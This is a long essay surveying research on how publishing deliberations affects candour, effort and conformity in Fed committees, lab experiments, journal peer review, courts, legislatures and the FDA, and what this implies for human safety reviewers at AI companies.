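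Even so, a newcomer could score higher on this measure of influence by conforming, without teaching anyone anything. The committee often returns to the same subjects from one meeting to the next. By one of the three measures of similarity, newcomers kept closer to their colleagues' topics in the policy discussion after 1993. If they had only learned to talk about the committee's usual subjects, their remarks would have resembled the next meeting more closely, and their scores would have risen. A junior safety reviewer who always raised the subjects that the chief executive was about to raise would also score well.

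The score also doesn't measure whether a member is right. A newcomer's score rises as much when a colleague takes up her topic to reject her argument as when a colleague accepts it. Hansen and colleagues claim only that publication meaningfully changed the information members had, and say that this alone does not imply better interest-rate decisions.

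## Are the decisions better or worse?

A committee may disagree less because its members have become better judges. Suppose two safety reviewers each judge 80% of models correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will disagree about 32% of the models. If both improve to 90%, they will disagree about only 18%. But if the second reviewer instead starts copying the first, they will never disagree, and the committee will be right no more often than the first reviewer alone. Dissents fall in both cases, so counting them can't show whether the decisions improved.

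Lacker (2024) sees scarce dissent as a bad sign. He suggests that the Fed consider whether engaging with a wider range of views would have led to better decisions in 2020 and 2021, when it held off raising interest rates. One episode cannot settle whether scarce dissent makes decisions worse. The Fed's rule on transcripts had not changed since the 1990s, so publication is unlikely to explain what went wrong.

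There is some evidence that a committee's disagreements contain useful information. When Ortiz and Rodrigo added the index of hidden disagreement in the Fed's minutes to 123 public data series, their measure of error in forecasting American economic growth fell by about 4%. Growth tended to be stronger than the public data implied when the index was high. But an index taken from members' own words in the transcripts did not improve the forecasts. We also cannot tell from outsiders' better forecasts whether the committee chose the right interest rate.

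To judge the decisions themselves, researchers need a way to tell which ones were right. They have tried this in two studies, one at the Federal Reserve and one in a laboratory, and reached opposite conclusions about whether publishing deliberations improves decisions.

### Estimating accuracy at the Federal Reserve

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) examines 347 meetings of the Fed's interest-rate committee from 1970 to 2008. Because formal votes hide much of the disagreement among members, it codes 5,570 recommendations that 102 members made in discussion. Members recommended something other than the committee's final decision 22% of the time, but dissented in only 7% of votes.

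Like earlier researchers, they found that members disagreed with the chair less often after the 1993 change. They counted a disagreement when a member wanted an interest rate at least a quarter of a percentage point from the chair's. Before the change, governors disagreed 29% of the time. Adjusted for economic forecasts and members' backgrounds, the disagreement rate fell by about 10 percentage points for the average governor and by 2 to 4 points for the average regional president, depending on the method.

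Nobody can look up the correct interest rate for March 1985, so the researchers built a model in which the economy is always in one of two conditions. In a "boom" the committee should choose the higher of two rates, and in a "recession" the lower. Each member has some evidence about which it is. Three things about her then determine what she recommends:

- **Information** is how reliably her evidence points to the true condition.
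- **Bias** is how much more she minds one mistake than the other. If she fears inflation more than unemployment, she will need less evidence of a boom before she recommends the higher rate.
- **Concern for reputation** is how much she wants outsiders to think she is an expert. Experts in the model always recognise the true condition and have no bias.

A member who is not an expert recommends the higher rate when

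probability of a boom, given her evidence ≥ π + Δ · (reputation she would gain by recommending the lower rate)

Here π is her bias, which is ½ if she minds both mistakes equally and lower if she mainly fears inflation. Δ is the weight she puts on reputation. If the deliberations are secret, outsiders see only the committee's decision, so her recommendation can affect her reputation only when it changes that decision. If they are public, her recommendation can affect her reputation even when it doesn't change the decision.

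The researchers estimated accuracy from patterns of agreement, reversing the calculation in the example of the two reviewers. If two equally accurate judges make independent mistakes and agree 82% of the time, each must be right 90% of the time. If their accuracy may differ, a third judge is needed, because three judges form three pairs, and the three agreement rates are enough to work out each judge's accuracy. Iaryczower and colleagues used a more elaborate version that draws on the Fed staff's forecasts and allows for members making one kind of mistake more often than the other.

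A member who often wants high rates in recessions and seldom wants low rates in booms evidently leans towards high rates. She may fear inflation, or she may think that outsiders admire toughness. The researchers separated these explanations by comparing recommendations before and after 1993. They assumed that publication changed how a recommendation affected a member's reputation but did not change her information or bias.

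By these estimates, the typical governor had better information and cared more about reputation than the typical president. Governors leaned towards lower rates, while presidents leaned towards higher ones. New committee members cared more about reputation than veterans did, which supports the assumption behind Hansen and colleagues' comparison of the two groups.

The researchers then calculated how accurate members would have been if the Fed had always published its deliberations during the period, and if it had never published them. With publication, members were right more often in recessions and less often in booms. After weighting recessions and booms by how likely each was at each meeting, the researchers found that members would have been more accurate overall with publication. This comparison suits someone who considers errors in recessions and booms equally bad. Someone who cared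 mainly about preventing inflation would have preferred secrecy.

### Why a biased member might become more balanced

The proposed explanation is that members hide their biases to look like experts. To see how this could work in safety reviews, suppose half the reviewers are experts who are always right, and the other half lean towards release. Given 100 dangerous models and 100 safe ones, an expert issues 100 warnings, one for each dangerous model. A reviewer who leans towards release issues 65, covering 60 of the dangerous models and 5 of the safe ones.

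Outsiders know these habits but cannot tell which models are dangerous. When a reviewer issues a warning, outsiders put the chance that she is an expert at 61%, because experts issue 100 of every 165 warnings. When she says "safe", they put it at 43%. A reviewer who leans towards release can therefore improve her reputation by warning about some borderline models she would otherwise have called safe. As she does this, her record becomes more like an expert's and she gains less from further warnings. A reviewer who is too cautious has the opposite incentive, to say "safe" more often.

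Something like this seems to have happened at the Fed. After 1993 the gap between the rates that presidents and governors recommended narrowed by about 0.07 percentage points, with presidents moving towards lower rates. The change is small and could have other causes, but it doesn't depend on the model.

Iaryczower and colleagues also found some of the harms that critics of publication predict. Members, especially presidents, became more inclined to contradict what outsiders already believed, like the reviewers who dissent for show. Governors agreed with the chair more often for the sake of their reputations, while presidents did so less often. Presidents still disagreed less overall, but conformity does not seem to explain why. The researchers estimate that the gain from suppressing biases generally outweighed these distortions.

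Presidents also focused more on their own regions once outsiders could read their words. Before 1993, a region's unemployment had no clear relation to what its president recommended. Afterwards, a typical president wanted interest rates 0.14 percentage points above the committee's choice when regional unemployment was 3 points below the national rate, and 0.14 points below the committee's choice when regional unemployment was a little more than 3 points above the national rate.

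The researchers suggest that presidents care about audiences at home, who judge the economy partly by local conditions. In their model, larger differences between regions led to more mistakes under publication but had no effect under secrecy. A committee of only presidents was less accurate than one of only governors, and publication widened the gap. Each member may therefore try to look like an expert to the people who matter most to her own career.

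### Committees in a Zurich laboratory

The economists Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes reached the opposite conclusion in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*. In May 2013, they had 132 students play 20 rounds of a game in a laboratory at ETH Zurich, in groups made up of a two-person committee and an observer. The groups changed every round.

1. A coin toss selected one of two jars. The blue jar held 11 blue balls and 9 red ones, and the red jar held 11 red and 9 blue.
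2. Each committee member had a 25% chance of being well informed. A well-informed member received a ball that always matched the jar's colour. A poorly informed member received a ball drawn from the jar, which matched it only 55% of the time. Members knew which kind they were.
3. Both members announced the colour of their ball at the same moment. They could lie or stay silent.
4. They chatted online for 90 seconds.
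5. They voted on the colour of the jar. The committee chose red only if both voted for it, and otherwise chose blue.
6. The observer learned the true colour and estimated the probability that a member was well informed.

Members earned two points for each percentage point in the observer's estimate and nothing for choosing the right jar. The observer could earn up to 100 points for an accurate estimate, plus 3 points if the committee correctly chose blue or 1 point if it correctly chose red. Participants earned an average of 47 Swiss francs for about two hours, plus 10 francs for turning up.

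The experiment compared three levels of openness. Some observers saw only the committee's decision, some also saw how each member voted, and some saw everything, including the chat as it happened.

When observers see only the decision, they have to give both members the same rating, so each member wants the committee to be right. The members should tell each other everything, and a poorly informed member should follow a well-informed one. Only a committee with two poorly informed members can then be wrong. These committees make up 56% of the total and are wrong 45% of the time, so a quarter of all decisions should be wrong.

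When observers see everything, a poorly informed member has good reason to hide that she is poorly informed. Changing her mind after the first announcement would reveal this, because a well-informed member never would. The theory therefore predicts that everyone will vote for the colour of her own ball, which is right 66% of the time. If the jar is red, the committee succeeds only when both members are right, so it should fail in 56% of cases. If the jar is blue, it should fail only when both are wrong, in 11% of cases. The average predicted failure rate is 34%.

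| | Decision only | Decision and votes | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who said how well informed they were | 92% | 89% | 50% |
| Claims to be well informed that were false | 1% | 8% | 51% |
| Well-informed members who lied about their ball | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Poorly informed members who followed a partner claiming to know better | 100% | 91–95% | 47% |
| Wrong decisions, blue jar | 28% | 16% | 16% |
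| Wrong decisions, red jar | 26% | 46% | 51% |
| Wrong decisions, both jars | 27% | 31% | 33% |

The secret committees, whose observers saw only the decision, behaved almost exactly as predicted. When observers could see everything, only about one in eight poorly informed members admitted to being poorly informed. Half of the claims to be well informed were false, but a partner who made such a claim and reported the other colour was still right almost three times out of four. More than half of the poorly informed members ignored such reports and stuck with the colour of their own ball.

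The overall difference between 27% and 33% is within the margin of error, although the differences for each jar are not. The committees on full view also had slightly luckier draws. If all the committees had shared all their information and used it as well as possible, the secret ones would have been wrong 26% of the time and those on full view 24%, according to figures in the 2015 draft. The secret committees were within one percentage point of their best possible result, and the committees on full view were nine points worse than theirs.

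Publishing only the votes did nearly as much damage. Almost a fifth of the well-informed members lied to their partners about the colour of their ball, although Fehrler and Hughes had predicted that they would talk as honestly as members of secret committees, since nobody could see the discussion. These members knew the right answer and could vote for it themselves, and observers who could see individual votes did not mark them down when the committee got it wrong. A well-informed member may also have hoped to stand out by misleading her partner.

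One benefit of full openness was that observers could better distinguish well-informed members from poorly informed ones. Observers who saw everything gave well-informed members an average rating of 61% and poorly informed members 29%. When they saw only the decision, the averages were 54% and 37%. An institution might use such ratings to appoint better committees, but the experiment could not show this benefit because chance decided who was well informed in each round.

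### Why the two studies disagree

Each study leaves out the main effect that the other one measures. Members of the laboratory committees did not care whether the jar was red or blue, so they had no biases for publication to correct. In the model of the Fed, members have biases, but each makes a recommendation from her own evidence without talking to the others. She cannot persuade a colleague, admit that she is unsure or defer to someone who knows more, so the model cannot capture any harm that publication does to discussion.

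The studies also start from different kinds of secrecy. The Fed had always published its members' votes, so the 1993 change resembles the laboratory's step from the second level of openness to the third. That step raised the share of wrong decisions from 31% to 33%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the harm in the laboratory came from the earlier step, publishing the votes. Compared this way, the two results are easier to reconcile than the studies' conclusions suggest.

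In the laboratory, opening the jar shows whether the committee was right. For the Fed, the researchers had to infer the right answer from members' agreement and the staff's forecasts, using a method that assumes members make mistakes independently. But Greenspan usually spoke first in the policy discussion, and the governors may have settled their differences in advance. If members echoed him or one another more after 1993, they would have shared more of their mistakes, and the extra agreement could have been counted as accuracy. This is a serious weakness in a study of publication, because critics fear that publication makes members conform, and this method could record that conformity as better decisions.

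The model also fits individual behaviour only moderately well. It correctly predicts 69% of recommendations, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin, though including concern for reputation significantly improves the fit. Another central bank could provide an independent check, but Apel, Blix Grimaldi and colleagues point out in *The effect of increased transparency on an individualistic monetary policy committee* that most empirical research on openness in these committees relies on the same change at the Fed.

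The laboratory evidence is firmer but comes from a more artificial situation. The students' pay depended on looking well informed, and they gained nothing by getting the decision right. Fed officials presumably care about the economy as well as their careers, so they should be more willing to admit ignorance when a colleague needs to know. But the students also had little to lose. Those who showed they were poorly informed, by changing their vote after a partner claimed to know better, lost an average of 0.65 francs, while a central banker or a safety reviewer could lose a promotion.

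Neither study accounts for changes in effort. The students could not improve their evidence by working harder. Iaryczower and colleagues left effort out because they argued that members have capable staff to study the economy for them and that misleading recommendations are the bigger problem. But Hansen and colleagues found that newcomers brought more data to meetings after 1993. If publication makes people prepare better, both studies may underestimate its benefits.

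### A biased reviewer and a doubtful one

Suppose a reviewer at an AI company has spent a year building a model's safeguards and badly wants it released. Her colleagues have read the same test results, so she has no private information to withhold, but she demands too much evidence of danger before she will object. If outsiders will read her recommendation and expect an expert to be even-handed, she has a reason to object sooner. The Fed study suggests that publication would help in this case.

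A second reviewer has no stake in the release. She has noticed something odd in the virology results but can't tell whether it matters, and she suspects that a colleague could. In private she would probably ask. If her question will be published under her name, she may keep quiet, like the students who would not admit to being poorly informed, and the colleague won't hear about the odd result. Publication would harm the decision in this case, and the harm would be greatest on a committee whose members each know something that the others do not.

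The first reviewer's incentive also depends on how common dangerous models are. In the earlier example, half the models were dangerous, so experts issued plenty of warnings. If only 5 in 100 are dangerous, an expert issues 5 warnings for every 100 models. The reviewer who leans towards release catches 3 of the dangerous ones but also raises about 5 false alarms, so she issues more warnings than the expert does. Outsiders who see only her verdict would put the chance that she is an expert at 39% if she warns and 51% if she says "safe". Publication would therefore push her further towards release, when she already leans too far that way. With these invented numbers, the incentive reverses when fewer than one model in nine is dangerous. The Fed's committee faced both booms and recessions often enough to avoid this problem.

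The effect of publication also depends on the voting rule. Fehrler and Hughes proved that an outsider can prefer publication even though it causes more mistakes, if she cares enough about avoiding a wrong change from the status quo. Suppose two reviewers must both agree before the company can release a model, and they behave like the students. Publishing everything instead of only the decision would reduce the share of dangerous models released from 28% to 16%, but raise the share of safe models held back from 26% to 51%. If dangerous and safe models were equally common, publishing everything would be better if releasing a dangerous model did at least twice as much harm as delaying a safe one. But if both reviewers had to agree before they could stop a release, publishing everything would raise the share of dangerous models released from 26% to 51%, and reduce the share of safe models held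 back from 28% to 16%.

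## What happened when other reviewers' work was opened

Most of the evidence so far comes from one Fed committee, which had a dominant chairman and changed its rules once. Journals, courts, legislatures and a drug regulator have also opened their members' work to outsiders, some in ways that allow a cleaner test.

### Reviewers at scientific journals

Before a journal publishes a paper, it asks other scientists to look for mistakes and recommend whether to accept it. Like safety reviewers, these scientists write down their doubts about other people's results, and someone else makes the decision.

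The best experiment took place at the BMJ, a British medical journal, between November 1999 and July 2000. *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010) reports that the journal randomly divided 558 papers into two groups, and that 471 of the papers stayed in the trial. Reviewers in one group were told that their signed reports might appear on the BMJ's website beside the paper. The others knew that their signed reports would go to the author but not to the public. Since all the reviewers signed, the trial tests the effect of telling them their reports might be made public, not the effect of removing their anonymity. Reviewers learned which group they were in before they read the paper, which is when psychologists would expect accountability to help most.

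Opening the reviews changed their scores very little. Two editors and the paper's author, none of whom knew which group the reviewer was in, scored each review from 1 to 5. The groups differed by 0.04 points on the editors' scores and 0.06 on the authors'. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference below 0.4 would not matter to an editor. Reviewers who expected a public audience reported spending longer, an average of 182 minutes rather than 157, although the true difference could be anywhere from 3 to 47 minutes. They may have spent the extra time polishing their prose, but the researchers did not record how they used it.

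The evidence on candour is weaker. Reviewers in the public group recommended acceptance 62% of the time, compared with 57% for the others. Chance could easily produce that gap, but the margin of error also allows for a rise of 13 points. Reviewers gave these recommendations on a questionnaire that the manuscript's author never saw, so a reviewer who softened her signed comments could still have recommended rejection. The quality score might also have missed the change, because it has no item for how critical a review is.

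The trial also provides limited evidence about willingness to serve. Of the 1,039 people whom the BMJ approached, 55% declined, but they did so before anyone told them which group they would be in, and the journal had no figure for how many would have refused an ordinary request. Nobody who had agreed dropped out after learning that the review might go online. But the people most afraid of publication had probably already declined, and van Rooyen and colleagues suggest that those who remained may have been unusually careful reviewers to begin with.

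An earlier BMJ trial provides better evidence, at least about naming reviewers. It randomly assigned reviewers either to stay anonymous or to be asked whether the journal could identify them to the author. According to a summary by ASAPbio, a group that promotes open publishing in biology, asking had no important effect on the quality of reviews, the recommendations or the time taken, but it led significantly more people to decline to review. Of those asked to be identified, 35% declined, compared with 23% of the rest.

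Reviewers may object more to the idea of signing their reviews than to actually doing it. The BMJ later made signed reviews its normal procedure, and its deputy editor, Trish Groves, reported in *Is open peer review the fairest system?* that only a handful of reviewers a year gave signing as their reason for declining. The journal also invited reviewers and authors to report any harm that open review had caused them, and received one report in nearly five years. The number who declined because of signing may be higher than reported, though, since a reviewer who expects trouble from a powerful author can simply say that she is busy.

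Another trial, at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, found some benefit from signing. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* reports that 245 of 322 reviewers (76%) in that trial agreed to sign, and that signed reports scored 5.5% higher for quality. Signed reports were also more courteous and more likely to recommend publication, so reviewers may have become both more careful and more lenient. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a recent survey of the research, finds that naming reviewers generally has a neutral to positive effect on quality. It also cites an analysis of journals published by MDPI in which signed reports were 15% longer, but reviewers for those journals choose whether to sign, and those who do may write longer reports anyway.

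#### Publishing reports without names

Most journals that publish reviews today let the reviewer stay anonymous. Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior*, studied five Elsevier journals that began publishing the reports on accepted papers, one in 2012 and four in November 2014. When inviting reviewers, the journals told them that they could not opt out of publication but could decide whether to reveal their names. The study covers 9,220 submissions and 18,525 reviews from 2010 to 2017.

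After allowing for the trend over time, Bravo and colleagues found no significant overall effect of publishing reports on willingness to review, recommendations or speed. The share of invited reviewers who agreed fell from 43.6% before the change to 30.9% after it, and the average review time rose from 28.2 days to 30.4. But the share who agreed was already falling as the journals sent out more requests, and a similar decline took place at five comparable Elsevier journals that published no reports.

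One group did become more lenient, the referees whom the database listed as neither professors nor doctors. They were therefore probably younger or from outside universities. Before the change they had been slightly harsher than professors, but during it their odds of giving a more favourable recommendation almost doubled relative to professors. Bravo and colleagues call the effects on this group minor. The effects may also reflect who chose to take part, since the same group became more willing to review. But as at the Fed, the people with the least standing seem to have reacted most, even though outsiders would not learn their names.

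Only 8.1% of referees agreed to be named, and they had written noticeably more favourable reviews than the others. They chose after finishing the review, so the prospect of being named did not necessarily make them kinder. A referee who has just praised a paper has an obvious reason to let its author know who reviewed it. If an institution lets reviewers choose whether to sign, the signed reviews will be mainly favourable.

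Larger journals have since followed. The Springer Nature journal *Nature Communications* offered to publish reviews in 2016 and made it compulsory in 2022, according to The Scientist's *Transparent Peer Review*. *Nature* gave authors the choice from 2020. Since 16 June 2025, it has published the reviews and the authors' replies with every newly submitted research paper it accepts, according to a Nature editorial (2025). Referees can remain anonymous. Springer Nature's press release, *Transparent peer review (TPR) now standard for all newly submitted research papers* (2025), describes the earlier trial as successful, but authors had to opt into that trial, so it is weak evidence of how referees respond when publication is automatic.

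### Judges on live television

Journal reviewers mostly work alone, so these studies cannot show how publication affects a conversation. Brazil's Supreme Court can provide evidence on this because its justices argue with one another in public. The sessions were already open to spectators, and a television channel has broadcast them live since August 2002. The American equivalent would be to televise the private conference where Supreme Court justices decide a case.

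Lopes (2018), in *Television and Judicial Behavior*, asked whether the justices would react like members of the Fed's committee, by sticking to prepared remarks, or like politicians, by making the most of free airtime. The study covers every case from 1988 to 2015 in which the court reviewed a law without a dispute between particular parties. It compares how much behaviour changed where television arrived with how much it changed elsewhere over the same period (a difference-in-differences design). Once they were televised, the justices wrote longer opinions, which they read aloud, and had longer discussions with colleagues. Hartmann, Almeida and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of “TV Justiça” in STF’s Decision-Making Process*, reached a similar result with a simpler before-and-after comparison.

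Newcomers at the Fed spoke less often and asked fewer questions once they expected readers, whereas Brazilian justices talked more. Lopes concludes that the justices behave like politicians and compares them with members of the US Congress, where, by one estimate, the arrival of the television channel C-SPAN added about two minutes of debate per bill in the House and four in the Senate. A longer opinion could also be a better one, since a judge who expects to defend it before the whole country may research it more thoroughly. An opinion's length is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Either way, the court decides fewer cases per session if each takes longer.

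People can deliberate at greater length without becoming more willing to change their minds. For *Big Brother is Watching the Court*, Silva (2018) interviewed 17 serving and retired justices between 2011 and 2013, promising not to attribute their remarks. They generally found it hard to change an opinion they had already stated in public. Those who called themselves willing to change their minds usually thought their colleagues were less willing. This is close to Madison's defence of the secret convention. But Silva had asked the justices to comment on that idea, and some may have agreed because it sounded reasonable. The difficulty also comes partly from the court's habit of reading out finished opinions, which would make it awkward for justices to change their minds even without a public audience.

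More talk does not mean more dissent either. Rosevear et al. (2024), in *Dissenting Votes on the Brazilian Supreme Court*, cite a count in which 72% of the court's abstract reviews between 1988 and 2014 were unanimous. In 2011 the justices voted unanimously to recognise same-sex civil unions, yet many wrote separate opinions, which can give a justice time on screen without dissenting.

### Delegates in Vietnam

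Brazilian justices keep their seats until retirement age, whatever viewers think of them. In Vietnam, the ruling Communist Party influences which National Assembly delegates may stand again and in which district. Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) ran a randomised experiment there, reported in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*.

Citizens could already watch parts of the assembly's sessions on television. The official transcripts were also public, but they ran to hundreds of pages, and the researchers needed over a month to work out how active each delegate had been. In 2010 they arranged for VietnamNet, a leading online newspaper, to give 144 randomly chosen delegates their own web pages. During the June session, each page showed the delegate's speeches and questions, with a daily scorecard counting the questions that were critical of the government. The newspaper wrote to these delegates about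 the pages. Another 318 delegates served as the comparison group.

The researchers looked at two activities, debates on bills and query sessions. In the debates, delegates comment on the text of a law, which takes work but seldom embarrasses anyone. In query sessions, they question ministers directly, and one transport minister had resigned after failing to defend his role in a corruption scandal.

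On average, the web pages had no detectable effect on either activity. The researchers then compared provinces, reasoning that a delegate had more to fear from a web page when more people at home could read it. They found that each extra internet subscription per 100 residents went with a larger drop in questions and criticism. By the model's estimate, a delegate with a page in Hanoi or Ho Chi Minh City, which had about eight subscriptions per 100 residents, asked one fewer question than a comparable delegate without one, and the critical share of her questions was 12 percentage points lower. She also gave about 0.6 more speeches on bills, which were safer than questions.

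This is the most striking result in any of these studies, but it doesn't depend only on random assignment. The researchers randomly chose which delegates got a page, but the result also depends on differences in internet access between provinces, which were not random. Most provinces had little access, with an average of between one and two subscriptions per 100 people, so the estimate relies heavily on a few cities that differ from the rest of the country in many ways. The researchers controlled for several of these differences, including wealth and population. The estimate also looks large for an assembly whose average delegate asked only 0.37 questions in that session, and it shrinks by roughly half when the comparison is with delegates' behaviour over the previous five sessions instead of just the last one.

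Delegates had reason to be careful. Before the 2011 election, the authorities renominated those with web pages about 10 percentage points less often than the others, although the evidence for this gap is only moderately strong. Each question that a delegate with a page asked was also associated with a drop of nearly five percentage points in her chance of promotion, from a starting level of 22%. Voters showed no sign of having turned against these delegates. Instead, the party seems to have punished them for questions it had always been able to hear, because the public could now easily hear them too.

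In *Sunshine works*, a reply published by the World Bank, Anderson disputes the conclusion that transparency did harm. That objection has some force because there was no average effect. A cautious reading is that publicity can silence critics when someone with power over their careers dislikes the criticism, and that in most of Vietnam too few people read the web pages for them to make a difference.

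### American state legislatures

Politicians who face competitive elections may react differently. During the 20th century, American states passed laws that required public bodies to meet in the open. Several legislatures later exempted themselves, but not city councils or school boards. Researchers can therefore study what happens both when a legislature opens its meetings and when it closes them again.

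*Does Transparency Inhibit Political Compromise?* (Harden and Kirkland, 2020) used this pattern to test the claim that legislators cannot strike deals in public. It found virtually no meaningful effect. States with open meetings passed roughly as many bills as before, were no more or less likely to finish their budgets on time, and had parties that were no further apart.

The study is stronger evidence against a collapse of compromise than against a modest decline. In supporting material, Harden and Kirkland treat an effect as negligible if it is smaller than half the usual spread between observations, which is a generous standard. The largest fall in lawmaking consistent with their estimates is about 107 fewer bills enacted a year in a legislature that considers 2,147. Their best estimates are much closer to zero, but a fall that large might be noticeable.

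Broadcasting legislative sessions made no more difference than opening meetings to the public. Lyons and Ryan (2025), in *Lights, Camera, Inaction?*, examined 91 state legislative chambers, many of which introduced complete live coverage of their floor sessions at different times between 1987 and 2022. They found no systematic change in polarisation, productivity or budgets, or in individual members' ideology, party loyalty and effectiveness. Results were similar in chambers that previously had little or no live coverage.

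Both studies measure what legislatures produce, not how candidly members talk. Lyons and Ryan point out that members may have moved their bargaining to private offices, so the discussion could have changed even if the laws did not. They also review research that found changes in speech. Members of the US House used more emotional language after C-SPAN arrived, and European legislators gave more divisive speeches and spoke more about their own districts when on camera.

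Some political scientists think the damage was greater in Congress. According to a summary from the Scholars Strategy Network, an association of academics, opening committees in the 1970s made members take harder lines and increased polarisation. The difference could be because those committees used to draft bills in private, so opening them exposed an earlier and more tentative stage of the work than a camera on the main floor does. But Congress is a single case, and many other things pushed its parties apart after the 1970s.

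In a later book, described in the University of Notre Dame's *Research shows government transparency benefits special interest groups not citizenry*, the same two researchers found that openness in state legislatures favoured interest groups over ordinary citizens. Lobbyists are paid to attend, while most voters never do, so who watches may matter more than whether proceedings are open.

### Drug reviewers at the FDA

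Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have the job most like a safety reviewer's. They study a company's test results and advise on whether a product is safe and effective enough to sell. The FDA publishes far more of their work than any AI developer publishes of its own reviewers' work.

When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, federal law requires it to publish the file behind the decision within 30 days, minus trade secrets and other confidential material. The file contains the scientific reviews by the agency's physicians, statisticians and other staff. It also contains a summary that must describe any important disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them. A division or office director who disagrees with the summary must add a separate review. The file also lists the employees who took part in the decision and consent to be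 named. Once a scientific review is final, neither its author nor a manager may alter it.

These rules have exposed some fierce arguments. In September 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease in boys, after Janet Woodcock, the head of its drug centre, overruled her review staff. Ellis Unger, a senior official who thought the evidence did not show that the drug worked, had appealed to the commissioner, who let Woodcock's decision stand. The agency published the memos from both sides. The staff had opposed their boss in writing even though they knew that outsiders would read their reviews.

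We can't tell from one famous quarrel how many smaller doubts reviewers left out. I know of no study that compares FDA reviewers' candour or effort before and after the agency began publishing reviews, and one would be hard to do. Congress imposed the current rules in 2007, but the agency had been putting many reviews online since the late 1990s, so there is no clear starting date. Reviews from before then would also differ because drugs, trials and the agency's templates have all changed.

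The FDA has been more secretive about drugs it turns down. When it decides not to approve an application, it explains why to the company in a complete response letter, and for decades it generally kept these letters confidential. In July 2025 it released more than 200 of them, for products it had later approved. That September it added 89 recent letters about products it had not approved, and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them.

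The FDA's letters give the agency's reasons but leave out the individual reviewers' memos. A reviewer who opposes a drug may therefore see her objections published if her managers approve it, while one who supports a drug they reject will usually see none of her work published. The BMJ and the Elsevier journals similarly published reviews only of papers they accepted. In each case, the reviewers most exposed to later embarrassment are those whose drug or paper was approved or accepted. It is too early to know whether publishing the letters has changed how FDA staff write, and the companies had always received them anyway.

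### Where the effects were largest

The table leaves out the state legislatures and the FDA, because nobody has measured any of these four outcomes there in a usable way.

| What became public | Effort | Candour | Participation in discussion | Willingness to serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed BMJ reviews, online | 25 more minutes, same quality | No clear change in private recommendations | Not applicable | No usable comparison |
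| BMJ reviewers' names, to authors only | No important change | No important change in recommendations | Not applicable | 35% refused, against 23% |
| Reports at five Elsevier journals, names optional | No clear change in speed | More lenient recommendations from junior referees | Not applicable | No clear change overall |
| Brazilian court's debates, live | Longer opinions | Justices find it hard to change a public opinion | Longer discussions | Not measured |
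| Vietnamese delegates' records, all provinces | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | Not measured |
| Vietnamese delegates' records, best-connected cities | More speeches on bills | Less criticism | Fewer questions | Not measured |

Candour fell most where others had power over the speaker's career. Vietnamese delegates, whose party could end their careers, became quieter where many people could read about them. Brazilian justices, who were hard to remove, talked more. Newcomers at the Fed, who still had reputations to make, prepared more and joined in less. This pattern fits the theory of career concerns, but the institutions differ in most other ways too. Only the Vietnamese comparison is within one institution, and it relies on differences in internet access, which was not randomly assigned.

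Revealing reviewers' names seems to affect who agrees to review more than publishing their reports does. More people refused to review for the BMJ when it wanted to tell authors who they were. The Elsevier journals had no detectable loss of referees when they published reports and let referees choose whether to sign them, which few did. No experiment has compared publishing reviews with and without names, so the difference could also come from the journals' fields or the 15 years between the studies.

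There is less evidence on hostile audiences. Authors in the BMJ trial scored reviews that recommended rejection 0.6 points lower than editors did, even though they had not seen the recommendation, so reviewers had good reason to expect resentment. But the journal never posted reviews of rejected papers, so reviewers were not publicly exposed in the cases most likely to anger authors. None of these studies covers reviewers whose words could be used in a lawsuit or a political campaign.

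We can learn almost nothing from these cases about the effect of publication delay. Brazil broadcasts its judges live, VietnamNet updated its pages daily, journals publish after months and the Fed after five years, but no institution has tried two different delays on similar reviewers. The Fed's newcomers changed their behaviour despite the longest delay, and the BMJ's reviewers barely changed theirs with a much shorter one, so a long delay evidently doesn't guarantee that people will speak as they did in private.

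## Do the findings hold inside AI developers?

The best evidence on effort and candour comes from the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, whose members work under very different conditions from safety reviewers at an AI company.

| | Member of the Fed's committee | Safety reviewer at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Job security | By statute, a president can remove a governor only for cause | Her employer can usually dismiss her at any time |
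| Employer's stake | The Fed does not set rates to make a profit | The company earns money by releasing models |
| Shares | May not buy individual companies' shares | Often owns shares in her employer |
| Other jobs | Banks, universities, government | A few developers, evaluators and public institutes |
| Readers | Investors, economists, Congress | The same, plus direct competitors |
| Liability | Lawsuits over an interest rate are hardly a threat | Users, victims and investors may sue the company |
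| Secrets | Some facts about banks and foreign governments | Weapons hazards, security weaknesses, trade secrets |
| Outcomes | Inflation and employment figures within a few years | Disasters too rare to judge her by |
| Time | Eight scheduled meetings a year | Sometimes weeks or days before a launch |

A reviewer who could lose her job has more reason to build a reputation outside the company, so publishing her comments under her name should make her work harder. It should also make her more guarded, because her managers, who can already read her comments, may mind them more when customers can read them too. Vietnam's ruling party seems to have minded its delegates' questions more when the public could read them.

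Because the employer has a stake in the release, publishing deliberations could make a reviewer more candid or less. A company that wants to launch a model wants to hear that it is safe, and outside readers who would blame the reviewer for approving a dangerous model could help her resist that pressure. But a published doubt can reduce the company's sales, so managers may discourage doubts that they would have tolerated in private. Marks, a researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Whether publication makes the reviewer more or less candid, she would probably prepare more, because approving a launch and delaying one will both draw critics.

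A reviewer who owns shares in her company can lose money by publishing her doubts. If she owns $2 million of shares and her comment lowers the price by 1%, she loses $20,000, and her colleagues lose money too. The same comment in an internal memo costs them nothing unless it delays the launch. Shares also give her a reason to look hard for a danger that could ruin the company, so they may increase her effort while reducing her candour. The pressure to keep doubts private may grow when the shares trade publicly. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for potentially record-breaking share offerings, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

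A company can also use shares to discourage criticism directly. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back shares that departing staff had already earned if they refused to promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it, and said it had never taken anyone's earned shares.

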